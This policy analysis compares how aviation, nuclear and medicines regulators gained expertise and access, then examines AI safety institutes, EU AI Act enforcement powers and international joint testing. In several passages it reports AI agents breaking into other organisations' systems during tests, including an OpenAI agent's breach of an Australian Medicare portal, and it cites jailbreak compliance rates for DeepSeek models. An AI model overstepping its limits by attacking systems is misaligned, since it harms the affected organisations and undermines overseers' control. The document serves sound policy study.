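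The FAA was probably right that the other authorities had no better technical data, since EASA did not have direct access to the crash investigation. The other authorities acted on the public fact that a new type of aircraft had crashed twice in five months in similar circumstances. They could do so because each controlled its own airspace. Australia also had little to lose, since none of its airlines flew the type, according to PBS NewsHour's *Which countries have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX jets* (2019). A country with legal authority and modest technical capability can therefore make a sound emergency decision when the warning signs are public.

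Deciding when the MAX was safe to fly again required much more expertise. EASA spent over 20 months on its own review, including flight tests and simulator sessions. Aviation Today (2021) quoted Ky as saying that his staff had "started from scratch" and that EASA would now examine American projects more closely. They found that damage to one bundle of wires could also force the nose down, a risk the original certification should have eliminated, and the wiring had to be changed before the aircraft could return. Australia did not have the capacity for such a review, and lifted its ban in February 2021 by accepting the FAA's conditions.

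Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, found a wiring problem in the 737 MAX that Boeing had missed. It was able to do so because its engineers had stayed in practice by certifying Airbus designs, and because Boeing could not sell the MAX in Europe without EASA's approval.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the cores of three reactors melted. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

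Japan's main nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its electricity. The regulators did not force the company to prepare for one. The regulators had also told operators not to worry about planning for a long loss of power, and then asked the operators to write the justification. The United States had ordered extra emergency measures at its own plants after the attacks of September 2001. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident if Japan's regulators had passed them on to TEPCO.

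The commission attributed the capture of the regulators partly to their lack of expertise. Officials who cannot write their own technical arguments have to take them from the industry, which is likely to argue against new costs. This supports the case for building a technical body such as AISI. But expertise would not have been enough in Japan, because the regulators already knew about the tsunami risk and had legal authority over TEPCO. They had no incentive to use that authority, since their own ministry wanted the reactors to run.

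Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 with the more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority and restricted the new agency's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. A minister who wants both AI investment and rigorous testing from the same developers has the conflict of interest that Japan was trying to remove.

### The Emirati nuclear regulator

The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear industry when it founded its Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation in 2009. That December, the country ordered four reactors from a Korean consortium for about $20 billion. The regulator's first director general was William Travers, who had been the most senior career official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He hired other experienced foreigners and specialist consultancies, while the authority trained Emirati staff to take over gradually.

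The Emirates chose a reactor design that Korea was already building at its Shin-Kori plant. The Emirati regulator used the Korean regulator's assessment of that plant as a starting point, so its own reviewers could concentrate on what would be different in the Gulf, such as warmer seawater for cooling, sand and heat. They approved construction of the first two reactors in July 2012, after a review of about a year and a half.

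This approach exposed the Emirates to Korea's problems. In 2012 and 2013, Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had falsified quality certificates for reactor parts. Cables at Shin-Kori then failed a safety test and had to be replaced, which delayed the plant that was meant to show the design worked. The first Emirati reactor was due to start in 2017, but its operator needed longer to prepare, and the regulator did not issue an operating license until February 2020.

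The Emirati case shows that a country starting from nothing can hire and borrow enough expertise to license a very complex product within a few years. It is weaker evidence that such a country's regulator can be independent. The state ordered the reactors, owns most of the company that runs them, appoints the regulator's board, and faces less scrutiny from parliament and the press than Japan's government did. The reactors have also run for only a few years, whereas Fukushima Daiichi had run for about 40 before the accident.

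The Emirates also had leverage that Britain lacks with AI developers. This was Korea's first export of a nuclear power station, so the Korean side had strong reasons to share what the Emirati regulator wanted to see. The Emirates could settle those terms before signing the contract. Britain's memorandums with AI developers do not make adoption of the companies' products conditional on access for testing.

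### Reliance and fees in medicines regulation

Medicines regulators have the most developed system for relying on one another. Under the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on reliance, a regulator may give significant weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority offers a faster review of a new drug if at least two regulators from a short list, which includes those of the US and the EU, have already approved it for the same use. The company must supply the full assessment report from one of them. The authority aims to finish such a review in 60 working days, compared with 270 for a full one.

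This is a stronger form of reliance than accepting an aircraft certificate. An assessment report includes the first regulator's doubts and the company's replies, so Singapore's reviewers can see how close the decision was. They can also apply what they know about their own population. For example, the epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a severe skin reaction in people with a gene variant that is much more common in parts of Asia than in Europe. In 2013 Singapore made testing for the variant standard for new patients of Asian ancestry before they start the drug.

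Large regulators can check a company's analysis themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely receives data on individual patients from clinical trials and repeats the company's analysis. European regulators have traditionally relied more on the company's analysis, but in 2022 they began a pilot project on using data on individual patients.

Drug companies pay for much of the work of regulating medicines. In a 2022 investigation for the BMJ, a medical journal, Maryanne Demasi found that industry fees provided 65% of the FDA's budget for human medicines, 86% of the British regulator's income and 96% of the Australian regulator's. The fees are compulsory, so a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a decision. AISI takes no fees from developers, but they can withdraw the access it needs, which leaves it more exposed to this kind of pressure.

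Research on the effects of fees is mixed. In the United States, Congress introduced them in 1992 along with deadlines to speed up reviews. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. In the same year, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Both studies could be right, since a deadline can make reviewers careless about a few drugs while patients benefit from getting the others sooner.

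If deadlines are the main danger, AISI should worry more about release dates than about money. FDA reviewers have months and can refuse approval if the evidence is inadequate, whereas AISI may get only days and cannot delay a release.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

The trusted regulators in these cases could all refuse a product, but so could the FAA and Japan's regulator. The power is necessary, but regulators that have it do not always use it. AISI does not have it, although the European AI Office has some powers of this kind. Refusing a model is also harder than refusing an aircraft. Australia could close its airspace to the MAX, but it could not keep out a model whose weights anyone can download, or stop criminals abroad from using a model against Australian targets. Australia's airlines lost nothing from the MAX ban in 2019, but its companies would lose a useful tool if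 the government blocked a leading model.

Governments have better access to some raw data in AI than in medicine or aviation. No drug regulator can repeat a large clinical trial, and few aviation authorities can flight-test an airliner, but AISI can run a model thousands of times, which gives it far more data than Australia receives with an aircraft certificate. But testing the product alone can miss important evidence. With the 737 MAX, some of the most important evidence about MCAS was in Boeing's records of a simulator session, and AI evaluators likewise depend on developers to share such records.

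Several sources of expertise protected regulators only when those sources were independent. Singapore asks for approvals from two agencies that each examined the evidence. Dozens of authorities had accepted the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, but their acceptance added little to the FAA's because they had all relied on the same incomplete account of MCAS. In frontier AI, AISI, CAISI and private evaluators such as METR have the advantage of designing many of their own tests, but they depend on the same few companies for early access. A government that sees three favourable reports should therefore ask whether the evaluators tested the same version of the model, in the same few days, with the same information from the developer.

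Safety standards are much less settled in AI than in aviation, and there is no agreed limit on the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. Aviation authorities have developed their standards over decades of accidents and can state how rare a dangerous failure must be. In the MAX's safety assessment, an MCAS failure that Boeing classed as hazardous could have a probability of at most one in ten million. That limit was only as sound as the assumptions about pilots behind it, but it gave reviewers something definite to check.

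Frontier AI differs from these industries most in how quickly new products replace old ones. Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within five months. An aircraft certificate stays useful for decades because the design changes slowly, and the Emirati regulator could build on Korea's work because it was licensing almost the same reactor. If an institute spent as long reviewing a model as EASA spent reviewing the MAX, hardly anyone would still be using the model when the report came out, although the institute's work on safeguards would stay useful for longer.

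Aviation also differs from AI in how accidents come to light. Airliner crashes are public knowledge, and international rules require an investigation in which the countries most concerned can take part. The evidence that an AI agent has deceived or attacked someone is usually in logs held by the developer or its customer. Outsiders learned about the July 2026 attacks in such detail because a public body had run the test and chose to publish its account. Unless companies report incidents in similar detail, a government might never see a pattern like the two matching failures that led so many countries to ground the MAX.

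The US government's attitude has also differed between aviation and AI. The FAA disagreed with EASA in March 2019, but it did not try to stop Boeing from giving EASA the data and simulator time needed for its review. American officials wanted foreign airlines to fly the MAX again, which meant satisfying foreign regulators. By contrast, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to make AISI wait, and neither company needed AISI's approval to sell a model in Britain.

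## Can legal powers supply what voluntary access lacks?

A developer that refuses to show AISI a model breaks no law. In the European Union, the European Commission could fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing it access, and in serious cases could take the model off the market. The Commission has held these powers only since August 2026, and it has much less experience of testing frontier models than AISI. Its first few months with them provide some evidence of how far a legal right to see a model can replace voluntary access.

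### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are powerful enough to cause harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce its risks.

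These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). For the first year, the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for a breach.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's safety documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office, which handles most of the enforcement, can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can use Article 93 to require changes, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

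These articles use the word "request", but *Article 101* allows fines for developers that intentionally or negligently fail to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. California's law on frontier models caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* by the law firm CMS.

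The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can see. Officials may inspect and alter the system's state while they interact with it. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show it what they tested. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). As written, they allow deeper access than OpenAI or Anthropic reported giving AISI in 2025, when neither mentioned sharing weights.

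The Commission may nonetheless have no right to this access before a model's release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. AISI often tests models at that stage, because developers agree to it. So the law gives the EU a right to deeper access than AISI usually gets, but probably later. Once the Commission suspects a breach, it can keep a model off the market on urgent grounds before it opens formal proceedings.

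A voluntary Code of Practice fills part of the gap before release. Developers that sign it promise to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks before placing it on the European market, and to release it only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They carry out this assessment themselves. The Code contains the EU's most detailed safety rules, but it binds only the companies that choose to sign it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Schwab and colleagues point out that following the Code does not give a company a legal presumption that it has complied with the Act. Only official technical standards could do that, and nobody has yet finished one for general-purpose models.

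### Who would do the testing?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its AI safety team had 38 people and its compliance team had 34. AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no law to enforce. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but Soares explains that these posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reported that about 40 new positions were expected during 2027, so the Office has had to start enforcing the Act without them.

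The Office can get outside help. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it and can issue a formal alert that prompts an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, including evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission can now appoint outside evaluators from the panel or a standing list, or hire them through an ordinary public contract.

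Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission has to consider whether the candidate shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. This rule is sensible, but a strict interpretation could exclude some of the best candidates, because groups such as METR and Apollo Research have built up much of their skill by testing models for the companies that made them.

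### The first investigations

Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, though Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with it.

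The most important case is the summer's security incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the European Commission documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that the Office had sent requests about security and outside evaluation, but did not name the companies. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

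Lawyers quickly questioned whether the Act applies to these incidents, because the models misbehaved in tests and the Act exempts research. Their argument is stronger for a model the company had not yet released than for one already on sale in Europe, because the exemption in the definition covers research only before a company places a model on the market. If they are right about unreleased models, the Commission has little authority over some of the most dangerous work developers do.

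By early December the Commission had apparently not used Article 92 to test a model, and it had not fined a developer under the Act. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and starting with questions is reasonable. Fines would also have political consequences. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

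### Europe and Mythos

European officials had little part in the discussions about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations. CMS, citing Politico, wrote that it was unclear whether the AI Office had seen the model. AISI, which had no legal powers, tested the model and published the results that month.

The Commission's enforcement powers were still four months away, and they might not have helped. The Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and Anthropic was not offering Mythos Preview to the public anywhere. CMS also considered a case in which someone outside Europe uses a model unavailable in the EU to attack European computers. The Act covers some AI systems whose output is used in the Union, but it is unclear whether this includes such an attack. A developer may therefore avoid European supervision of its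 most dangerous model by not selling it in Europe, even though the model could still be used against Europeans.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, The Next Web reported. This was about three months after the model's launch, and Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and it got the model through negotiation. The Commission's new powers may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but there is no public evidence of this.

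The Commission had a better legal argument in September than in April. The Act regulates models, and Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5. The Commission could therefore argue that Mythos 5 was already on the European market as Fable 5, and demand to test it without Fable's filters. It does not appear to have tried this, and Anthropic might well dispute the argument in court.

A legal duty to give access might also help a company resist a request like the one the White House made in September, at least for a model already on sale in Europe. It would not help against an export ban, because the company would presumably withdraw the model from Europe, and the Commission would then have little basis for demanding access.

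### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Few other governments have tried to bind developers. Schwab and colleagues searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry guidance in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI, adopted or published by 30 July 2026, that dealt with assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or reporting serious incidents. Where a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The study leaves out defence and national security because governments often keep such rules secret.

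The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation in 16 of the jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and the rest are in guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. Four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation. Of those four, only Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act apply to the company that built the model.

Even among the voluntary provisions, ninety provide for self-assessment and only thirty for assessment by an independent third party. Some let the organisation choose between the two. Most name a type of test without specifying what counts as passing it. Only two of the 136 call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, one in the EU's Code of Practice and the other in AISI's description of its methods.

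Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The institutes of the UK, Canada, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Australia have no enforcement powers. Some governments instead use their existing power to set conditions on what they buy. Japan's 2026 rules on buying generative AI require suppliers to pass checks before officials use a product and again after a major update. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system would resist being shut down. These conditions bind only companies that want to sell to government.

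The study has some limits, most of which it acknowledges. It counts provisions, but their number is a poor guide to how strong a jurisdiction's rules are. It records each body's formal powers but not whether the body has the staff to use them, which makes the AI Office look stronger than it is. Its categories are also based partly on the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. These limits do not affect the main finding much, because whether a body has legal power over developers is a yes-or-no question.

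Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would place binding duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect their country's bill to go further in its current form.

### Korea's binding duties

A binding law can still be weak, as Korea's is. Its Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI businesses to assess and manage risks. Like the EU, Korea applies its strictest duties to models that cross a technical threshold, and the government can also designate a model. Schwab and colleagues found that, in their sample, only the EU and Korea already had general risk-assessment duties on developers in force. But the Korean law mainly covers risks to things such as infrastructure, public health and fundamental rights, and it doesn't name the most extreme dangers, such as help with biological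 weapons or loss of control.

The study is inconsistent about whether Korea requires evaluations. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of the Korean law as one. This is perhaps because Article 30 is fairly soft. It calls on companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI checked or certified in advance. The law's largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A fine that small would hardly affect an American developer, so Korea has to rely mainly on companies' wish to stay on good terms with its government.

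### The British debate on statutory powers

The UK has gone back and forth over whether to give AISI legal powers. Clark's ministerial answer in July 2025 did not mention AISI and left most AI systems to existing regulators. This works quite well for a medical chatbot, which a medicines regulator can examine, but less well for a general model that can break into computer networks, because the danger exists before anyone has chosen a use for the model and no existing regulator is clearly responsible.

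Narayan, the AI minister, took a firmer line at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, after AI agents had attacked real organisations that summer. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Infosecurity Magazine reported that he also announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

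Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the announcement for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, such as hospitals and power companies, and not to the company whose model attacked them. She seems to be right. Narayan could ask a developer to hold back a dangerous model, but nothing he announced would let anyone force it to. A duty to report also helps only if someone notices the incident. Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that it had taken months to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal.

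Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to the same bill that would go much further, letting a minister order a data centre or AI system to shut down as a last resort if it threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office rejected the idea, saying that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This objection is fair for a model running in California, but weaker for a system in a British data centre that is causing harm in Britain.

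In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence by a system's ability to overpower or get round human authorities. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. As reported, neither Sobel's bill nor the Lords amendments would give AISI the right to test a model before release, which it lacked when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The Business and Trade Committee's proposal for a separate regulator with legal powers over developers comes closer to providing that right.

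### Would compulsion end candid cooperation?

Jonathan Reynolds warned that a testing law could lead Britain to lose access to frontier models. A milder possibility is that developers would keep providing models but stop being candid. AISI's best work on safeguards relied on weekly or even daily contact with engineers, who built special versions of their systems and explained the results. A law requiring this would be hard to write. A company that fears a fine is also likely to choose its words carefully, and Mondaq's article on the first European requests advises companies to review their answers thoroughly before submitting them.

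Formal requests also depend on officials knowing what to ask for, because Article 91 requires the Commission to specify the information it wants. An aviation regulator with the same power could have asked Boeing for every document on the 737 MAX's known flight controls and still missed MCAS, because Boeing had described it as part of an existing system. An engineer might have mentioned it in an informal conversation. The EU's arrangement makes such conversations riskier for developers, since the AI Office both tests models and helps to prepare fines. If AISI kept testing while a separate regulator enforced the law, engineers would have less reason to be guarded, unless AISI had to pass on everything it learned.

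The European evidence so far gives this argument only limited support. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their security incidents before making them public. They did this just before the Commission gained the power to fine them, so the prospect of fines did not stop them from reporting the incidents and may have encouraged them to do so. Anthropic also put Fable 5.1 on general sale a month after the powers took effect. However, the Commission has not yet imposed a fine under the Act or publicly demanded a model's weights, and companies may become more guarded when it does.

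Critics of the voluntary system reply that developers cooperate only while it suits them. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said after Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. The 30 or more companies that ignored the AI Office's informal talks in Europe are better evidence than the Mythos 5.1 decision, which the US government probably influenced. A voluntary system works worst with companies like these, and some of them may most need supervision.

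The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of information. OpenAI and Anthropic helped AISI test their safeguards partly because the tests led to useful repairs, which they would still want if a law required basic access. Companies have less to gain from sharing their training methods or an embarrassing internal result. AISI receives little information about training now, so a law requiring it would put little candour at risk. Britain could therefore probably require a minimum, such as a fixed number of days with each model before its release, without losing most of what AISI gets voluntarily. Some developers might respond by giving only the minimum, but that would still be more than AISI received with Mythos 5.1.

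A developer is more likely to leave the British market than the EU's, because it would lose far fewer customers. Britain could reduce this risk by setting requirements close to the EU's, so that complying with both laws would cost a developer little more than complying with one. However, the EU has no clear right to test a model before release, which is the power AISI most needs, so Britain would have to introduce that power without a clear EU precedent.

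## What can countries with small safety institutes do?

Britain founded its institute, AISI, before anyone else and has funded it far more generously than most governments have funded theirs. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in its first financial year. That averages about A$7.5 million a year, a sixteenth of AISI's budget. At the top salary AISI pays its researchers, A$7.5 million would employ about 28 people for a year and leave nothing for computing.

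Money probably helps Britain get access to models indirectly, by paying for people whose findings developers want. If so, a small institute would have to become useful in some area before it could expect much access. Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, wrote in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations) that AISI gets models early because of its funding, and that Australia had no chance to test Claude Mythos Preview. But CAISI's budget of about US$10 million is less than twice Australia's, and developers give it models because it belongs to their own government.

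Running tests costs less than designing them. If tokens cost US$5 per million, ten attempts at a simulated network with 100 million tokens each would cost US$5,000. Designing a test that is difficult for the latest models takes skilled people much longer. AISI, for example, spent five months building Zero Energy.

### Institutes in Japan, Singapore, Korea and Canada

Singapore's institute has about A$11 million a year and Canada's about A$50 million over five years, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Both are therefore closer in size to Australia's institute than to Britain's. Singapore made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute in May 2024. Canada started its institute that November and does much of the work through the research organisation CIFAR and the National Research Council, so it pays for academic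 research as well as government projects.

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside a public information technology agency. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, and the government planned to double that number quickly and eventually reach about 200. Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff.

Small institutes differ in which developers they work with. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025, five months before its agreement with Australia. Korea's institute began by forming a consortium with 24 Korean companies, universities and research bodies. It can reach Korean developers more easily than American ones, but the Korean models are less capable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites Korean government figures showing eight notable models from Korea in 2025,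 against 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

Japan's institute published guides to evaluation and red-teaming in September 2024 and later released free evaluation software. These help Japanese companies test their own systems, but a minister cannot learn from a testing guide how dangerous a particular model is. The small institutes' best-known tests are the ones they have run together.

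### Australia since April 2026

Australia has signed agreements faster than it has published results. After signing its memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026, it agreed with Britain in May to exchange expertise on new capabilities, risks and testing methods (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026). It signed a similar agreement with Canada that month. Australia also has a memorandum with Microsoft that provides for technical exchanges and collaborative research with the institute (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft*).

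Australia may gain more from its agreement with Britain than from its agreement with either company, because Britain's AISI has already made many of the mistakes a new institute would make. But AISI may not be free to share what developers have told it in confidence.

Assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton said in his July speech *AI Safety Forum* that Australia's safety institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. He did not name the models or give any results. He also said its staff included people who had worked at AISI and Google DeepMind, so Australia had hired people with some of the tacit skill that it could not have learned from papers.

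The institute released its first publication in August. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the government commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The publication covers AI agents that deal with other organisations' agents, where no single organisation can see the whole system. The researchers distinguished agents under one organisation's control, agents whose owners share some rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. For each case they listed possible failures, who could prevent them, and where nobody currently can. A second project, led by the national science agency CSIRO, studies how people can oversee very capable systems. Neither project seems to need privileged access to a model, so they are weak evidence of what the Anthropic memorandum has produced.

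An attack on a government website gave a better idea of the institute's standing at home. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but told Services Australia, the agency responsible, only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, that afternoon.

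According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. That day, a member of a minister's staff had asked whether the agency had involved the institute, and warned that people would ask when the institute was told. The agency was sensible to call the cyber specialists first, since the urgent task was to secure the portal. But it had apparently not thought of the institute as a source of help with an AI agent that had attacked the agency.

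The breach changed Australian policy more than the memorandums had. On 10 November the government announced that it would require frontier developers operating in Australia to secure their models during both development and deployment, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says that a new regulator would enforce these duties and that the institute would supply technical expertise. The government plans to legislate in 2027 but has not yet published a draft or decided which companies the law would cover.

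This is close to the division of work that Byrne's committee proposed for Britain. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia a "first mover" (*Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, The Straits Times, 2026). The law would put Australia ahead of Britain, though the EU already has such powers. It would also make the institute's small size a more serious problem. With a few dozen people, the institute would be in much the same position as the FAA office that supervised Boeing, and would depend on OpenAI or Anthropic to point out what was new.

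### Joint tests

Small institutes can share the work of learning to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which all five belong, began its joint exercises in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. They tested its general knowledge, how well it worked in several languages, and how often it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. They mainly wanted to learn how separate institutes could get comparable results.

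The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and Korea, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The members tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades.

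The network's report on the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The AI grader was also more reliable in some languages than others, so a government that relied on it alone could mistake a grading error for a weak safeguard. The members recommended culturally adapted translations and clearer instructions for the people who check grades.

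The exercise was fairly large overall, but its 6,000 prompts, spread evenly over ten languages and five types of harm, give only 120 for each combination. If a model answers safely about 90% of the time, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 8 percentage points between two languages on one type of harm. A ministry could therefore use the results to decide what to test further, but should not draw strong conclusions from small differences.

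In July 2025 the same members tested AI agents on subjects including fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and AISI led on cybersecurity. They used public tests on both open and closed models, and aimed to study problems of method rather than rank the models.

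These exercises are good training for a new institute, because its staff run the same test as AISI's and can find out why their results differ. The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, and members did not need anyone's permission to test open-weight models. Australia's institute has also contributed to the network's guidance on automated tests, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), so it has had some say in methods that others may adopt.

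The exercises have done less to help governments judge new models. They took months to run and report, and the models tested were already public. Nine institutes using the same prompts and AI grader may also make the same mistake, as aviation authorities did when they all relied on Boeing's account of the 737 MAX. Native speakers who check the grades in each language reduce this risk somewhat, because they know things the other members don't.

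### Testing models that anyone can download

An institute that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it, fine-tune it and examine its internal activity for as long as it likes, and no developer or foreign government can withdraw it. The equipment is affordable. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from late 2024 with 671 billion parameters, fits on a single server with eight of the larger AI chips, and an institute can rent such a server by the hour.

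The American centre, CAISI, showed how much such tests can reveal when it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. Under a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The US Commerce Department promoted the result as evidence that American AI is superior, so foreign readers had some reason to want a second opinion. Any institute could have provided one, because the weights were public. Only a few organisations can check a test of an unreleased closed model in the same way.

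Tests of open models also give a rough idea of what closed models can do. AISI's figures suggest that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If so, the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can (2^(4/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7)). An institute that found an open model completing five-hour tasks could therefore guess that the best closed model can complete tasks of about nine to 14 hours.

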